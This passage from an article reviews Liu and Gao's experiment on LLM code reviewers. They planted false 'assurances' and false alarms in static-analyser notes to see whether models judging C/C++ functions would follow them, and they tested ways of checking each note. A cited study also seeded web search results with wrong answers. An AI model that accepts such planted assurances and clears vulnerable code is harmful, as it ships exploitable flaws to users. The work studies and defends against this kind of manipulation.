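In a second trial, the same model looked for vulnerabilities in 30 pairs of faulty and repaired C and C++ functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly without help and 11 with the analyser's notes. When the notes came as a checklist, it judged 5 or 6 correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

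Liu and Gao read the answers and found that the model's statements about individual lines were almost always correct. It went wrong by overlooking details and misjudging the importance of those it noticed, as with Qwen3-4B and the palindrome programs. In several cases the model gave up a correct judgement because of a note.

### One function with true and false notes

The main experiment used 916 pairs from PrimeVul, the collection of known vulnerabilities also used to test CPRVul. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies produced 16,572 verdicts. Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser, which examines one function at a time. For each risky operation, such as an array access, the analyser lists the conditions that hold on every path to that operation and any protection the function lacks.

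One of their examples comes from gpac, a multimedia toolkit. They don't name the function, but the details match `svc_parse_slice` in Debian's *av_parsers.c*, an old copy of the source file. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-40568* (2022) records a buffer overflow in that function. The relevant lines are:

```c
pps_id = bs_get_ue(bs);         /* line 10 */
if (pps_id > 255)               /* line 11 */
    return -1;                  /* line 12 */
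si->pps = &avc->pps[pps_id];    /* line 13 */
si->pps->id = pps_id;           /* line 14 */
```

The program reads an unsigned number from a video file and stores it in a signed variable, so a very large number such as 4,294,967,286 becomes negative, in this case −10. The negative number passes the check in line 11, and line 14 then writes to memory before the start of the array. The fix makes line 11 reject negative numbers too.

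The notes about line 13 might look like this, in paraphrase except for the quoted assurance:

| Version of the function | Kind of note | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | True | The index is at most 255, but nothing rules out a negative one |
| Faulty | False assurance | "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)" |
| Repaired | True | The index is between 0 and 255 |
| Repaired | False alarm | Nothing rules out a negative index |

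A reader can tell that both notes are false by reading the function. Line 12 only returns −1, and line 11 of the repaired version contains the check that is missing according to the false alarm.

The experiment had six conditions, with the same code and the same task in each:

1. No notes.
2. All the analyser's true notes.
3. Only the true notes about operations that the repair affects.
4. Only true notes about other operations.
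5. False assurances, for faulty functions only.
6. False alarms, for repaired functions only.

The main comparisons are between false notes and true notes about the same operations, so every model had notes to read in both cases.

### What the notes changed

Liu and Gao tested a DeepSeek model with and without reasoning and found that all the true notes together raised accuracy by two percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7). Limiting the notes to the operations that mattered gave gains of four and six points, which could be chance. The small effect isn't surprising, because the notes contained only information already available in the function.

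False notes had a larger effect, which depended on what they claimed. The table shows the first four configurations:

| Model | Faulty functions found, true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
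| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The drop is statistically significant for deepseek-chat but not for deepseek-v4-pro, because that model judged only 29 of these faulty functions. False assurances cut detection significantly in four of seven other models, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max.

False alarms didn't significantly lower the accuracy of any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it for two. A model that read a false alarm typically examined the flagged line, found the check and labelled the alarm a false positive.

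However, every function with a false alarm had no real flaw, so a model would score better by clearing more of them whether it read the code more carefully or just became more lenient. No condition combined a false alarm about one line with a real flaw in another, so the experiment could not show whether a model stops looking after refuting an alarm and misses a flaw elsewhere.

The effect of the false assurances is also hard to isolate. A true note about a faulty function often identifies the missing check, so replacing it with an assurance removes a hint as well as adding a false statement. Deepseek-chat's detection rate for faulty functions was about six points higher with the relevant true notes than with no notes, so roughly half of its 11-point drop may come from losing that help. Liu and Gao did not run the seven further models without notes, so the same estimate isn't possible for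 those models.

### Measuring which way the verdicts moved

A model's general tendency to accept or reject code limits how much a note can change its accuracy. Even with true notes, qwen-plus flagged most of the repaired functions, like the models that rejected correct code in short exercises. It cleared only 31% of them, so false alarms could mislead it on at most that 31%.

Liu and Gao therefore introduced what they call a direction-aware measure, which records how far false notes move verdicts towards the notes' own claims. For deepseek-chat the calculation looks like this, if every answer contains a verdict:

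| Verdict that agrees with the false note | With true notes | With false notes | Shift towards the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty function called safe | 25% | 36% | +0.11 |
| Repaired function called vulnerable | 33% | 21% | −0.12 |

The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. The true figure is slightly lower because the model gave no verdict on two of the faulty functions it had previously found. If a model followed both kinds of note equally, with a shift of 0.11 each, the asymmetry would be zero.

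The first four configurations had a mean asymmetry of 0.13. Liu and Gao then wrote down their hypothesis and fixed the analysis before running seven further models. Those models had a mean of 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24, and six of the seven had a positive value. False assurances moved their verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The one model without a positive value, kimi-k2.6, flagged 79% of functions when given true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much.

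The replication is good evidence that the two kinds of note have different effects. But the measure is less of an advance on accuracy than Liu and Gao suggest. "Safe" is the wrong verdict on every faulty function and "vulnerable" is wrong on every repaired one, so each shift equals the loss of accuracy, apart from the few answers without a verdict. The measure combines the two losses in one number, but it can't remove the influence of a model's leaning toward one verdict. Liu and Gao acknowledge that its size still depends on how far that leaning lets the verdicts shift.

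### Models can check assurances but often don't

The deepseek-chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, as measured by a count of phrases such as "false positive". Most of the other models showed a similar gap. They often repeated a false assurance as fact and moved on to another part of the function. Liu and Gao attribute the gap to models searching for something when told it is missing, but ending the search when told it is present.

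The prompt may have contributed to this. It presented the listed conditions as "guaranteed on every path" and the analysis as exact for the function's code. It described a concern only as something "this function itself does not guarantee", which leaves open that a caller might guarantee it. The prompt therefore gave the models less reason to check a guarantee than a concern.

To find out whether deepseek-chat was able to refute false assurances, Liu and Gao asked it to check each note against the code without judging the function:

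| Notes checked | Number | Share the model called false |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances | 251 | 76% |
| False alarms | 428 | 79% |
| True assurances | 203 | 2% |
| True concerns | 488 | 45% |

When asked, the model refuted false assurances about as often as false alarms, so the gap in the main experiment seems to come mostly from the model not verifying the claims. Some of the gap may still arise because assurances are harder to refute, since the model must establish that the code contains no check, rather than just find one. The model refuted all the false notes for 48 of 57 repaired functions but for only 36 of the 57 faulty ones.

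In the last row of the table, the model rejected 45% of the true concerns, so part of its apparent skill with false alarms is a tendency to dismiss alarms in general. A concern need not be a bug, but a model with this tendency would miss defects if it were used to filter warnings. In EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 also dismissed real bugs when it could overrule the analyser. Liu and Gao advise developers to worry more about an analyser's guarantees than about its alarms. That makes sense for false notes, but true alarms evidently need some protection from being dismissed too.

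### An instruction that failed to replicate

Liu and Gao first tried to make deepseek-chat more careful by changing how the notes looked or what the prompt said about them:

- Rewording each assurance as "to verify: the tool reports" raised the share of faulty functions found despite false assurances from 64% to 82%.
- Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised the share by 11 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of methods tried.
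- Printing the text of each cited line next to the note made no difference. In the gpac example, the model would have seen `return -1;` beside the claim that this line checks for negative numbers.
- Deleting all assurances, true and false, didn't help with the false ones, and it cost 10 points of detection when the notes were true.

The last result supports the suspicion about lost hints. Deleting the notes' false assurances about the missing check did not help the model find more of the flaws.

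The rewording gained detection on 16 functions and lost it on one, but Liu and Gao had used those same functions to pick it as the best of four methods, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's effect. On new functions, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, with 10 gained and five lost, which could easily be chance. They report this failure and used separate functions to develop and test everything that followed.

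### Checking each note separately

The final method has two steps. First, the model checks every note against the code in a separate call, quotes the deciding line, and marks the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear. Then it judges the function, given the confirmed and unclear notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts.

On the functions used for development, this raised detection from 59% to 72% when the model was given false assurances. Silently removing the refuted notes raised detection by only six points. Having the model give a verdict before it saw any notes raised it by five, but this was the only method that made true notes measurably useful.

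Liu and Gao then tested the chosen method once, on 300 pairs that they had not used before. The table shows the share of faulty functions found, with the true-note figure for deepseek-chat worked out from the published difference:

| Model | True notes | False assurances | False assurances, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| qwen-plus | 89% | 78% | 84% |

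The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is significant (p = 0.002), and the method did not lower the model's accuracy when the notes were true. The six-point gain for qwen-plus is not significant (p = 0.13). When the notes were true, qwen-plus's detection was five points lower with the method, which could also be due to chance.

False assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's score on these functions by only about six points, so after the check it did better than with true notes. The list of refuted claims probably helped it find the flaw. For example, an entry showing that the code contradicts "pps_id >= 0 is checked" identifies exactly which check is missing. All the false assurances in the experiment concerned operations near the repair. A real analyser's mistakes would be more scattered, so a list of them would be a weaker guide.

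False assurances had hardly affected qwen-plus on the first set of 83 faulty functions, but in this test they lowered its score by 11 points. A model that seems unaffected on one sample of this size may therefore still be susceptible.

### Stronger models and facts from other functions

Nine of the eleven configurations ran without reasoning and the other two with little, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Evidence from other tools suggests that stronger models may have similar problems. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) changed web search results to contain plausible wrong answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and on 33 to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. Unlike in Liu and Gao's experiment, instructions to verify results helped the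 models that received them. Web search is a different task, though, because the model can't check most facts against anything in the prompt.

Liu and Gao fabricated the false notes in their experiment, so they knew which notes were true. Each false note was wrong about something visible in the function. A real analyser makes other kinds of mistakes, such as overlooking a caller, and some of those would be harder to refute.

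The notes also covered only C and C++ functions judged in isolation, at most 150 lines long in the main set. The analyser ignored callers and callees, so the experiment did not test cross-module dependencies, where an analyser has the most to add. The gain of two points therefore does not measure the value of notes about those dependencies. For example, a true note that `erealloc` never returns a null pointer could have corrected GPT-4o's verdict on the repaired `enl_ipc_get`.

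A false note of this kind could also do more harm than the ones Liu and Gao used, because nothing in the function under review contradicts it. A separate check limited to `enl_ipc_get` would have to mark the note as unclear. The model would also need the code of the other functions involved to confirm or refute it.
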